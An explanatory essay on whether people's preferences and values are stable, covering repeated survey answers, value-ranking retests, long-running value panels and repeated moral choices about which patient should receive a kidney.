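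A university that assigns new students at random to halls in different parts of a city could run a version with restaurants. Students would eat once at each of the same ten restaurants in their first month, then go wherever they liked. Years later, after moving elsewhere in the city, they would rank the ten restaurants from a printed list. If they still favoured the ones near their first hall, that would be evidence that habit had helped create their preferences. If rankings no longer differed by hall, discovery would be the better explanation, though early habits could also have worn off after the students moved.

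## Identical survey questions asked twice

Experience may settle a person's preferences, but their answers can still vary when a question is repeated. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that many people change their answer when asked the same political question again, even about issues that have been in the news for years. Researchers still disagree about whether these people have no opinion, have one that the question measures badly, or work out a new answer each time.

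### Answers with no opinion behind them

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Their party loyalty was far more stable, which is surprising if people support a party because of its policies.

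Answers in the first interview also predicted answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If opinions had been drifting, people's answers should have matched less well over four years than over two. Converse concluded that the public consisted mainly of people with firm opinions that never changed and people with "nonattitudes", who had no opinion and picked a side more or less at random.

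This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing. But a very different model can fit just as well if you look only at which side people took. In that model, everyone has a real leaning, half the public leans each way, and each person gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time.

| | 30% have a fixed opinion, 70% toss a coin | Everyone leans one way |
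| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer twice | 65% | 65% |
| Same answer three times | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same answer four times | 39% | 36% |

With three interviews, every possible sequence of answers is as common under one model as under the other. The models differ only with four or more interviews, and then only slightly.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, favoured an explanation closer to the second model. He attributed nearly all the inconsistency to measurement error, arguing that vague questions and answer categories make it hard for people to report their opinions. Heise's method would also treat the differences as unreliability, because they didn't grow over time.

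Converse had considered this objection. He found that people who had shown elsewhere in the interview that they cared about an issue gave much more stable answers on it, although the wording was the same for everyone. So the question can't be the only source of unreliability. But this doesn't rule out Achen's explanation, because people who follow an issue may find it easier to guess what a vague question means.

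### Answers from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. They thought that most people have plenty of thoughts about political issues but no single opinion. As in Koriat's later account, people draw on considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side. The theory makes three assumptions:

- Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
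- They answer by averaging the considerations they have in mind at that moment.
- Which ones they have in mind is partly chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to be among them.

In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people about policies such as government spending and what came to mind, then repeated the questions a month later. One teacher strongly favoured more spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. Zaller (1992), in *Coming to terms with response instability*, calls comments like these some of the best available evidence on what survey answers mean.

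When interviewers asked people for their thoughts before they answered, about three-quarters showed some sign of mixed views. People's thoughts also correlated with their answers, at about 0.40 on average when the thoughts came first and 0.70 when they came afterwards. The lower figure is probably the safer guide, because people who have already answered may look for reasons to justify their answer, as participants in another study did when researchers tricked them into defending a face they had rejected.

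Zaller and Feldman also cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of one half of the sample were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, and 73% of that group were willing to let communist reporters in. Random answers can't explain a difference this large. The question about American reporters presumably made people think about fairness.

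In a later reconsideration of his work, however, Zaller accepts that his model overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find hard to shape.

The three explanations make different predictions about repeated answers:

| Explanation | Why answers change | What should make them more stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No opinion | People without an opinion pick at random | Asking only people who care about the issue |
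| Measurement error | People with stable opinions struggle with vague questions | Clearer questions |
| Considerations | Different thoughts come to mind each time | Bringing the same thoughts to mind each time |

### Repeating a question within one survey

King and his co-author Libby Jenke, also a political scientist, tested these explanations in a series of 59 surveys. They define the instability rate as the share of people who answer the same question differently, and they set three conditions for interpreting it:

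- Nothing material has changed between the two questions that would give people a reason to change their answer.
- People don't remember the question or their first answer.
- Anyone who drops out before the second question is no more or less consistent than those who stay.

The first condition often fails over long periods. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) analyses data in which 41% of people changed their answer to a four-option question about financial risk between 2007 and 2009. The financial crisis came between the two surveys, so some of them had probably become more cautious. But shortening the gap makes people more likely to remember their first answer.

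Jenke and King avoided long gaps by using a question that people forget quickly. Respondents read about two invented candidates for office and say which one they would vote for. In an example from King's slides, a 52-year-old Republican who opposes abortion is running against a 60-year-old Democrat who supports abortion rights. The Republican favours giving undocumented immigrants citizenship or guest worker status, which the Democrat opposes. The example includes a table of 13 characteristics for each candidate.

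People then answer a few similar questions about other candidates before the original pair comes up again. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. In a further check with 106 people, described in the supplementary appendix to Jenke and King (2026), those who said they remembered the candidates were no better at recalling their own choice than those who said they didn't.

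Across 53 of the surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. Jenke and King compare this with a 1948 panel of voters in Elmira, New York, who reported their vote choice twice, a month apart. Some people missed the second interview, so Jenke and King give a range of 11% to 33%, depending on how those people would have answered. They stress that the midpoint of this range, 22%, is close to their own average.

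I wouldn't read much into that match, because the range is wide and the Elmira voters were choosing between real candidates, so some could have changed their minds over the month. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 80% of the time. AI simulations of the same people, also run twice, gave the same answer about 95% of the time.

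An average of 23% also doesn't show how instability varies between people. The same average could arise if everyone gave their usual answer 87% of the time, or if 46% of people tossed a coin each time and the rest never changed their answer.

The researchers usually swapped the candidates' positions when they repeated a question, so someone who always picks the candidate on the left would count as changing their answer. Some of the 23% could therefore be a predictable effect of order, like many people's preference for the first of two identical wines.

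### Testing better wording and consistent reminders

Jenke and King tested the measurement-error explanation by comparing four old questions from a long-running survey of American voters with improved versions from 2008. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly more for the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

These comparisons were too small to show that wording hardly matters. Each had 106 to 120 people, split between the two versions. With groups that small, the difference would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not, even if a new wording cut instability from 25% to 12.5%.

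Jenke and King also point out that removing bias from a question needn't make answers more stable. Adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might push people towards the pro-life answer, but it would do so each time they were asked. That is true of bias, but Achen was concerned with vagueness, which could lead the same person to interpret the same question differently the second time.

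Another of their surveys suggests that stability does depend on the question. They asked eleven questions twice and found that people changed their answers more often on questions that took longer to answer. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation, which used a seven-point scale. Part of this difference comes from the number of options, since even a move from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as a change.

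Researchers tested the considerations theory by giving people the same reminder before both questions. Some people read quotations from politicians about the importance of having young people in office. If answers change because people have different thoughts in mind each time, a consistent reminder should make them more stable, but it made almost no difference.

But the reminders don't seem to have kept people's thoughts the same. According to Jenke and King's appendix, the reminder about age moved people's first choices by 11 percentage points and had almost no effect on their second. The reminder about gender had no detectable effect on the first choice but moved the second by 11 points. A reminder that affects only one of two answers can't make them more consistent, so this result is only weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman.

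The appendix also tests whether people change their answers because they like both candidates about equally. They changed their answers more often when the candidates had more in common, but about 20% still did so when the candidates differed on all six characteristics. Jenke and King think that choice should have been much easier, so something else must be causing the instability.

However, two candidates who differ in every way can still be almost tied. If you prefer one candidate's party and experience but the other's age and personal qualities, more differences may only give you more to weigh. A better test would use pairs in which one candidate is better on every point that matters to the respondent.

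### Choosing when you know the odds

Jenke and King also tried to remove any doubt about which option was better. They ran eight experiments, telling people the odds in most of them, and counted how many people chose stochastically (with some randomness). In the first experiment, people voted for four offices, knowing only that for each office candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and candidate B a one in four chance.

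A deterministic chooser, who always picks the option more likely to be better, would vote for A all four times, but 45% of people didn't follow a deterministic rule. The average across the eight experiments was 50.5%, and it stayed high even when the researchers first checked that people understood the instructions.

Jenke and King favour probability matching as the explanation, in which people choose each option about as often as it is likely to be right. For example, if candidate A has a 70% chance of being better in each of ten elections, a person who matches probabilities would vote for A in about seven of them.

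| Strategy | Votes for A that are right | Votes for B that are right | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always vote for A | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Vote for A seven times and B three times | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 5.8 |

Matching gives worse results on average, but researchers have found it in thousands of people and in animals including pigeons, fish and bees. Jenke and King say that when they put the ten-election problem to an audience, usually only a few people say they would vote for A every time, even when the audience is made up of decision scientists.

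If people choose each answer with a probability that matches how likely they think it is to be right, their answers will vary even when their beliefs stay the same. A person who chooses A with probability 0.7 will give different answers on two occasions 42% of the time.

Splitting votes isn't necessarily random, though. Someone who worries that A might be the wrong choice for every office might deliberately give one of the four offices to B as insurance, even though this would lower the expected number of good results from 3 to 2.5. If they split their votes the same way every time, their instability would be zero. In one of the other experiments, people divided ten votes between two described candidates, and a 7–3 split might only express how much they preferred one of them.

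Two of the experiments avoid most of this problem because people made the same choice twice, with other questions in between. But one of these fits probability matching badly. The better candidate had a 90% chance of being the right choice, so matching predicts that 18% of people would change their answer. Jenke and King classed at least 45% of people in every experiment as choosing stochastically, which is closer to the 50% expected if people tossed a coin each time. They also swapped the candidates' odds for the second question, so anyone who clicked on A both times without reading would have picked the worse candidate once.

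Jenke and King also report that people voted less consistently when they knew only the odds than when they read descriptions of the candidates. So people probably answer ordinary questions less randomly than the experiments with odds suggest, though those experiments do show that people don't always choose the option they have most reason to think is better.

### Time and attention

Some instability comes from people not paying attention. In Jenke and King's surveys, people who spent about two seconds on the question about the candidates changed their answer roughly half the time, as they would if they were answering at random. People who took longer changed their answers less often, but the rate levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds.

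People who answer quickly may differ from others in other ways, so the researchers also assigned time limits at random. Instability was again about 50% with a limit of two seconds and fell to 26% with six, so rushing does make answers less stable. But instability levelled off at longer response times, and people who took a minute or more still often changed their answer. This is some of the best evidence that carelessness can't explain all of the instability.

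Mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task, seems to matter less. Straight after a question about candidates, 26% of people said their thoughts had wandered. The instability rate was 21% among people who said they had stayed focused and about 10 percentage points higher among those whose thoughts had wandered. Even if mind wandering caused the whole difference, eliminating it would lower the overall rate by less than 3 points.

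It isn't clear that mind wandering causes instability. Jenke and King tried to increase mind wandering by asking people to think about their most important tasks for the coming week, and to reduce it by having them write down what was on their minds. Neither attempt worked. They also showed some people a video about mindfulness and others a Tom and Jerry cartoon, but this had no effect on instability.

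People's worries before the survey predicted instability more strongly. Those who said they were very preoccupied with things like money, work or their health had an instability rate 13 points higher than those who weren't preoccupied at all. Instability was 11 points lower in the oldest age group than in the youngest. Older people took longer to answer and reported fewer distractions, which might explain the difference.

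### Whether the results rule out construction

Jenke and King conclude that people have clear preferences on many issues and that much of the instability comes from "intrinsic human stochasticity", or randomness that is part of being human. They compare repeating a survey to scanning the same patient twice. The images would differ even with a perfect scanner, because the heart beats and the lungs move.

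The evidence for some randomness is good. People change their answers within minutes, when hardly anything else has changed, even when they take their time. The evidence that their preferences are stable is weaker, because the researchers build stability into their definitions. They define a preference as a fixed fact about which option is better for a person, whether or not the person knows it. A preference in this sense can't change unless something material does, whatever answers people give.

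Their other arguments for stable preferences come from outside the experiments. Surveys have produced consistent findings for decades, and political campaigns and advertisers usually find it hard to change people's minds. These are good reasons to think people have lasting loyalties and values, but nobody could have had a stored preference between two candidates the researchers had just invented. People must have worked out their first answer on the spot, presumably from their existing views on parties and policies, and may have done the same the second time.

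An eye-tracking experiment by Jenke and King supports this. They recorded where people looked while reading about the candidates, and found that people whose gaze paths differed more between the two occasions were more likely to change their answer. They count this as human randomness, but you would also expect it if people construct a preference from whichever facts they happen to notice.

They acknowledge that lasting dispositions and judgements formed when needed can be "observationally equivalent", meaning both would produce the same data. Koriat's results had the same problem, since a fixed preference with noise explained them just as well as sampling did.

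Construction could even look like probability matching. If you answer with the first thought that comes to mind, you will choose each candidate as often as your thoughts favour it. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) proposes more broadly that mental noise arises because the brain makes judgements by sampling possibilities at random instead of working through all of them. If so, randomness could be part of how people construct preferences, and finding it wouldn't be evidence against construction.

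### From invented candidates to favourite restaurants

The 23% figure is probably too high for most choices between familiar restaurants, because the candidates were strangers, the descriptions were long, and nothing depended on the answer. If you have eaten at both the trattoria and the bistro many times, choosing between them is probably more like Koriat's everyday choices, where only 3% of answers changed.

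Ranking similar items may be a closer comparison to listing favourites. In Chen and Risen's experiment, students ranked art prints twice, and the correlation between the two rankings implies that about 16% of the pairs changed order, if liking and noise both roughly follow bell curves. A person probably likes their top ten restaurants about equally too, so a similar figure for restaurants wouldn't be surprising.

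Memory also affects the two tests differently. Jenke and King's respondents could see both candidates, so they couldn't leave one out by forgetting it, as someone listing favourite restaurants can. They were also unlikely to notice the repeated question, whereas people writing a second list of favourites will know they have written one before.

Jenke and King recommend asking the most important question twice in the same survey to measure how unstable the answers are. To test restaurant preferences, you could include some pairs of restaurants twice among dozens of others on the first day, then ask about them again four weeks later. If 10% of answers changed within the first day and 25% changed after four weeks, the random variation within a day would be unlikely to explain all of the later changes. People might recognise some repeated pairs and repeat their answers, though, which would make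 the first figure too low.

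## Ranking values and moral priorities on several occasions

Someone who ranked equality first in March and ninth in April might wonder what they believe, while someone who dropped a noodle shop from their list of favourites would have little to explain. Values seem more fundamental than tastes, and psychologists who study them usually expect them to be more stable. They define values as abstract ideals that guide people in many situations, and they often assume that each person holds them in a lasting order of importance. This is the retrieval view applied to values.

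### Ranking freedom and equality

In the 1960s, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach developed the Rokeach Value Survey, a well-known test of how people order their values. It has two alphabetical lists of 18 values each. One contains terminal values, or states worth reaching, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace. The other contains instrumental values, or ways of behaving, such as being polite or courageous. People rank the values in each list by their importance to them, and each ranking puts 153 pairs in order.

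In *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (1967), Rokeach's student Hollen reported retests of two forerunners of the survey, with twelve values in each list. In the first retest, 210 students at Michigan State University ranked both lists twice, seven weeks apart. The median rank correlation between a student's two rankings was 0.65 for each list. Hollen calculated that moving every value by three places would give a correlation of 0.62.

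If importance and noise both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.65 implies that about 27% of the pairs of values changed order, compared with about 16% for Chen and Risen's art prints. The comparison favours the prints, because students ranked them twice in one session, but it gives no evidence that people rank values more consistently than pictures.

The top and bottom of the rankings were much steadier than the middle. The table shows the median number of places a value moved, depending on where the student first ranked it.

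| First rank | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal values | 0.55 | 1.78 | 2.52 | 1.92 | 0.33 |
| Instrumental values | 1.17 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.92 |

Random reranking would have produced the opposite pattern. The top value, which can only move down, would have moved 5.5 places on average, and the sixth only 3. So most students knew which values mattered most and least to them. Salvation moved less than any other value, presumably because religious students put it near the top, others put it near the bottom, and neither group had to think long.

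A handout on the University of Colorado's website, *Rokeach Values Survey*, has people tick five values in each list and rank only those. They therefore don't have to rank most of the middle values, whose order is unstable, though the fifth and sixth values may still be nearly tied.

### Clearer words, less stable rankings

Before the second retest, the researchers replaced some of the values and added a short definition to every value, such as "courteous, well-mannered" for polite. Among 218 new students, the terminal rankings were not significantly more stable than before, and the instrumental rankings were significantly less stable. If vague questions make answers unstable, as Achen argued about political surveys, the definitions should have made the rankings more stable.

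The researchers had replaced five of the twelve instrumental values, which could have made the others harder to rank. If Hollen is right, the definitions are also part of the explanation. He suggests that students had read some of the words unfavourably when they had no definitions, which gave them a reason to rank those values low. Once every value had a flattering definition, the students had to choose between twelve values that all sounded good.

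The students' doubts hardly predicted which rankings changed. This seems to conflict with Koriat's finding that people are less confident about answers they later change, but Koriat asked about confidence in each choice, while Hollen asked one question about the whole list, after the second ranking.

Hollen concluded that most of the instability came from the ranking task rather than from differences between people. But one of his explanations suggests that people may not have had a complete order to measure. A person would need to have faced a conflict between wisdom and a world of beauty at least once to have settled which matters more, and such conflicts are rare. He compared the task to ranking vegetables and flavours of ice cream on a single scale. A person might have a firm order within each group but have to invent an order between them.

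Practice may make answers about values more consistent. In an earlier study that Hollen describes, thirty students took another values test seven times, a month apart. Correlations between repeated tests averaged 0.79 over the first four and 0.93 over the last three. The students could have been discovering their values, settling on some, or remembering their earlier answers.

Feather's *Value change among university students* followed up students at Flinders University in Australia who had completed Rokeach's survey in early 1969. By mid-1971, some were still at Flinders, some had moved to other institutions and some had left higher education. The average order of values had changed little and was similar in all three groups.

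Averages can hide a lot of individual change, though, as they did in the Spanish survey on states of health. The Flinders averages show that the students didn't shift much as a group, but they don't show how many students changed their own order.

### A person's own order and their place among others

Long panel studies avoid this problem by following individuals. Many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten broad values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, while opposite ones, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. In Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate values or short descriptions of other people instead of ranking them. Researchers often subtract each person's average rating from all their scores to show which values that person puts first.

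"Stable" can mean two things in these studies, as this made-up example shows:

| | Helping others, 2008 | Excitement, 2008 | Helping others, 2020 | Excitement, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 9 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Bram | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Carla | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

All three people rate helping others above excitement both times, so each person's own ranking of the two values is stable. But Anna has gone from the highest rating on both values to the lowest, and Carla from the lowest to the highest, so the order of the three people has reversed.

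Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured both kinds of stability in 1,599 Dutch people over twelve years. The participants rated 36 items from Rokeach's lists on seven occasions, and the researchers grouped most of these items into nine of Schwartz's values.

The average correlation between a person's rankings in 2008 and 2020 was 0.61, and the median was 0.70. The correlation was below 0.47 for a quarter of people and above 0.84 for another quarter. The average was lowest for the youngest generation, at 0.48, and highest for the baby boomers, at 0.64.

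People's positions relative to one another on each value were less stable, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the nine values. One reason is that most Dutch people put kindness and loyalty near the top and excitement and social recognition near the bottom. Even two strangers' orders would therefore probably agree to some extent, and this agreement accounts for some of the 0.61. The 0.44 leaves out the shared order and measures only how stable the differences between people were.

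The twelve-year correlation of 0.44 is not far below the correlation of 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were two years apart on average. If people's places had been changing quickly, the correlation should have fallen much further over twelve years. By the same reasoning as Heise's method, and assuming steady drift, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.55 and a twelve-year stability of about 0.80. Most of the disagreement between surveys would then be noise.

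In similar calculations for four people with developmental disabilities, the stability of food preferences was 0.78 and that of leisure preferences was 0.26 after only one year. The people and measures are very different, but the contrast with values is large. Values seem to last much longer than tastes, though they may be no more repeatable from one month to the next.

The Dutch figures may be somewhat too high for people in general. Leijen and colleagues included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered the first. They were older and slightly better educated than the original panel, and people who keep answering surveys for twelve years might also lead unusually settled lives.

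### Values that change with age

Values change in adulthood, often in the same direction for many people. In the Dutch panel, the youngest generation, aged 21 on average at the start, came to care more about security and independence and less about excitement and social recognition. Older generations changed less. Pleasure and comfort mattered more to younger generations than to older ones, but no generation's average rating of them changed significantly over the twelve years.

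Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues found that values changed in similar ways in two German panels (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023). One panel followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and the other covered 26 years and drew on 19,566 people from the general population. Values continued to change up to the age of 40. As people got older, concern for others and for order and tradition became more important, while success and power became less so.

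The survey of the general population wasn't based on Schwartz's theory, so Smallenbroek and colleagues measured conservation, Schwartz's term for valuing security, conformity and tradition, by how important people considered a happy partnership and having children. Some of the apparent rise in conservation may therefore reflect only that people in their twenties and thirties were starting families.

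When most people's rankings shift in the same direction, the cause could be ageing or events that affected everyone, such as the financial crisis of 2008, but not noise. These changes are real but too slow to explain why a student's ranking changed so much in seven weeks.

### Two patients and one kidney

People rarely have to rank values in the abstract and more often face decisions in which one value counts against another. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) studied such decisions by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney.

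Participants judged sixty pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session. To make these harder to recognise, the researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts about each patient. They analysed the answers of 19 people in a study that used four facts per patient and 52 people in another that used five.

These are two of the repeated cases from the larger study:

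| | Clear case, patient A | Clear case, patient B | Contested case, patient A | Contested case, patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of all choices | 99% | 1% | 53% | 47% |

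People gave their own usual answer 99% of the time in the clear case and 86% of the time in the contested case. Boerstler and colleagues put the average rate of changed answers in controversial cases at around 10 to 18%, though the rates for the individual cases they list range from 10 to 14%. Some people never changed their answer to a contested case, and others split theirs evenly. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to any of the six repeated cases.

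These rates are not directly comparable with the lower-stability figure of 23% that Jenke and King found for invented political candidates, because Boerstler and colleagues counted how often people departed from their own most common answer. If someone chooses patient A eight times out of ten, 20% of their answers count as changed, but two of the ten answers picked at random have a 36% chance of disagreeing. After this conversion, and allowing for differences between people, the instability rate for the contested cases in the larger study is about 20%, close to Jenke and King's figure.

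The 86% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for each of twenty answers would match their own most common answer 59% of the time on average.

### Close calls and slow answers

The clear case provides the kind of comparison missing from Jenke and King's test of very different candidates. The two patients differ on all five facts in both the clear and the contested case, but in the clear case one has the advantage on almost everything that people seem to care about, and the instability nearly disappears. So the instability depends on how far the differences cancel out rather than how many there are.

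To measure how close a call each case was for each person, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight the person gave to each fact. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the patients on that fact and added up the results. In the contested cases, people whose totals were further from zero changed their answers less, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

This method is slightly circular because the researchers used the answers to the repeated cases to help estimate the weights. A person who wavers over a case will therefore tend to get a total near zero for it. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the later and larger kidney study, avoided this by estimating the weights from the other cases only, and still found more instability in close calls. A weakness of its method is that someone who answers erratically gets small weights, which makes every case look close.

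Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the three contested cases of the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual answer and six when they gave it again. Koriat found the same pattern. Very fast answers were unstable in Jenke and King's surveys, but those answers were often careless. When people are paying attention, a slow answer suggests that they found the choice hard.

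Some people may have changed their answers because they thought the two patients had equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone with a stable view that either choice is acceptable could still choose differently each time.

### Changed answers and changed rules

A person's answers could also change because they have changed how they decide. They might weigh every feature at first and later consider only years of life gained. *Moral Change or Noise?* looked for such changes in 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each patient now had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

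The researchers measured the stability of answers in much the same way as before, using six repeated cases. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time. In Thurstone's model, those rates correspond to gaps of 2.2 to 1.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. The gaps would be larger if the percentages measured how often two answers disagreed.

To measure changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all sixty of a person's answers from one session and another to all sixty from the next. Each model had a weight for each feature. The researchers then used both models to choose between patients in 10,000 random pairs. If the choices often differed, after correcting for chance, they called the person "model unstable".

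They divided people at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

| | More stable models | Less stable models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More stable answers | 147 | 49 |
| Less stable answers | 55 | 153 |

The table shows that people with more of one kind of instability tend to have more of the other. If the two were unrelated, each group would have about 101 people. The table can't show how common instability is, because splitting people at the median always puts about half of them on each side.

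Noisy answers make fitted models unstable, which is one reason the two go together. If a person's priorities never change but they sometimes slip when two patients are closely matched, the slips will fall on different cases in each session, so the models will differ too. Models can differ even when people are perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed one strict rule, and the models fitted to different sessions of their answers agreed only 89% of the time, because sixty answers are too few to determine the rule. For real people in the same study, the figure was 80%. Slips might account for much of that difference, since the simulated people never made any.

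Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person. Strangers' models would probably have agreed less if Boerstler and colleagues had fitted them to one session from each person. They used all of each person's sessions, which gave these models several times as many answers.

*Moral Change or Noise?* argues that changed answers aren't just random noise, because people changed them more often when a case was difficult. This doesn't follow, because Thurstone's model of random noise predicts the same pattern.

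Better evidence of real change is that a person's models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, which independent noise wouldn't cause, although the correlation was weak (-0.12). People with stable answers also came to rely more on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have been settling on a rule, as people seem to with practice, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut.

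The evidence that priorities changed greatly in the least stable group is less convincing. The researchers report that these people's weights moved further from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift. But they calculated the total by adding up the size of every change so far, so it could only increase, even if the weights were moving back and forth around the same values.

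### Predicting people who change their answers

The researchers also trained models to predict held-back choices. A neural network trained on each person's own choices was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people with less stable answers and less stable models than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. When the researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more mistakes overall.

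Noise alone would cause some of this. If a person gives their usual answer to a case 80% of the time, even someone who knew their priorities perfectly could predict only 80% of their answers to it. But constant noise wouldn't make predictions worse over time, and predictions for the least stable group did get worse. When the neural network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, its errors increased with the number of cases since training. The increase after training on the second session was not quite significant. Either changing priorities or growing carelessness would explain this pattern.

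Both groups of researchers worry about AI tools that learn moral priorities from people's choices. Developers usually ask people only once, so a tool for ranking kidney patients could learn a preference that a person wouldn't have expressed two days later. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases are the most informative about how someone weighs one consideration against another, but people also change their answers most in these cases. For clear cases, they think a single survey may be enough.

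*Moral Change or Noise?* adds that the right response depends on why someone changed their answer. A tool should probably adopt the new answer if the person reconsidered, but ignore it if they were tired. The choices alone don't show which happened, so the paper recommends asking people for their reasons as well. The participants in both studies were members of the public making imaginary decisions, and doctors might be more consistent.

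### How a steady ranking can leave choices unsettled

A person can rank their values in the same order every time and still change their mind about which patient should have priority. Suppose someone cares about years of life gained, time spent waiting and number of dependants, and the weights they give these vary a little from day to day. Patient A would gain more years of life, while Patient B has waited longer and has more dependants. If the choice is close, a small change in the weights can reverse it without changing the order of the values.

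| | Monday | Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on years of life | 6 | 5 |
| Weight on waiting time | 3 | 3.5 |
| Weight on dependants | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total for patient A | 6 | 5 |
| Total for patient B | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 3.5 + 2.5 = 6 |
| Choice | A | B |

On both days, this person would rank years of life first, then waiting time, then dependants, yet their choice of patient reverses. If patient A had also waited longer, A would have been chosen both times, by 9 to 2.5 on Monday and 8.5 to 2.5 on Thursday, despite the small changes in weight.

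The ranking doesn't determine the choice because it doesn't specify how much of one value outweighs a given amount of another. Someone may care more about years of life than waiting time, but the ranking doesn't show whether ten more years of life outweigh four more years of waiting for them. They may have a stored answer and apply it with some noise, or they may have to work one out for each pair of patients.

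Conversely, a student may reorder the middle of a list of values and still make the same decisions. If the weight on waiting time fell to 2.4 on Monday, waiting time and dependants would swap places in the ranking, but A would still win, by 6 to 4.9.

People's stated priorities may not match their choices, either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched choices least well among the people with the most stable answers, who relied on only a few features but said that more had mattered. The differences between groups were only just significant, and there were no such differences when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

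A ranking may also stay the same because its terms are vague. Someone could put equality first every time they take Rokeach's survey but mean different things by it. One day they might mean that everyone should wait their turn for a kidney, and another day that a young patient should have the same chance as anyone else of reaching old age. These meanings could favour different patients.

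## What instability shows about stable and coherent values

People change some of their answers when they rank restaurants, art prints or values again, and it is tempting to conclude that human values aren't stable or coherent. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Someone with a stored ordering of restaurants would write the same list twice.
2. People don't write the same list twice.
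3. So people don't have a stored ordering of restaurants.
4. Values are like restaurant preferences in this respect.
5. So human values are neither stable nor coherent.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 is weaker, because a person can have many stable preferences without a complete ordering.

### Would a stored ordering produce identical lists?

A person with a preference ordering would give the same list of favourites every time only if they reported the ordering perfectly and never revised it. Noise and forgetting can change a list even when the person's tastes stay the same. Someone who had a bad meal in week 3 may have revised their ordering and still have one.

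A defender of the argument could weaken the premise to say that someone with a stored ordering would write lists that differ only because of noise, forgetting or a real change of taste. This is much more plausible, but the argument then needs evidence that people's lists differ for some other reason, and two lists written under the same conditions can hardly provide it.

Slovic explains that theories of rational choice assume invariance: a person's preference shouldn't depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. If it does, no utility function can represent the person's preferences. Invariance still allows someone to give different answers in March and April. So the experiment that reversed restaurant choices by rearranging the facts is better evidence that people lack coherent preferences than any number of mismatched lists.

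### Do people write different lists?

Most top-ten lists probably change order when people repeat them, because even the low rate of change in the everyday choices Koriat studied would be enough to reverse a pair or two.

A mismatch between two lists refutes only the claim that people store an exact ranking and report it without error, which hardly anyone would defend. The test requires an exact match because a stored ordering, in the full sense, ranks every pair. But in the two lists with restaurants A to M, which fail this test, 18 of the 21 pairs of shared restaurants kept their order, and most people would say that the writer has a fairly clear ranking.

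### Simonson's pillow

Part of a 2008 dispute among consumer researchers was whether mismatched lists show that people have no stored ordering of preferences. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepted that context often influences choices but argued that researchers had overstated how far people construct their preferences. In his view, much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparisons are in front of them. For example, you may not know how much a quiet dining room is worth to you, but you can easily tell which of two is quieter.

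Simonson proposed that people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them. His rejoinder to his critics, *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who has never tasted liquorice or chilli peppers. He assumes that how much the person will like them is already largely determined, although the setting may mask it. These dormant dispositions aren't stored attitudes, and they can change before the person tries the food.

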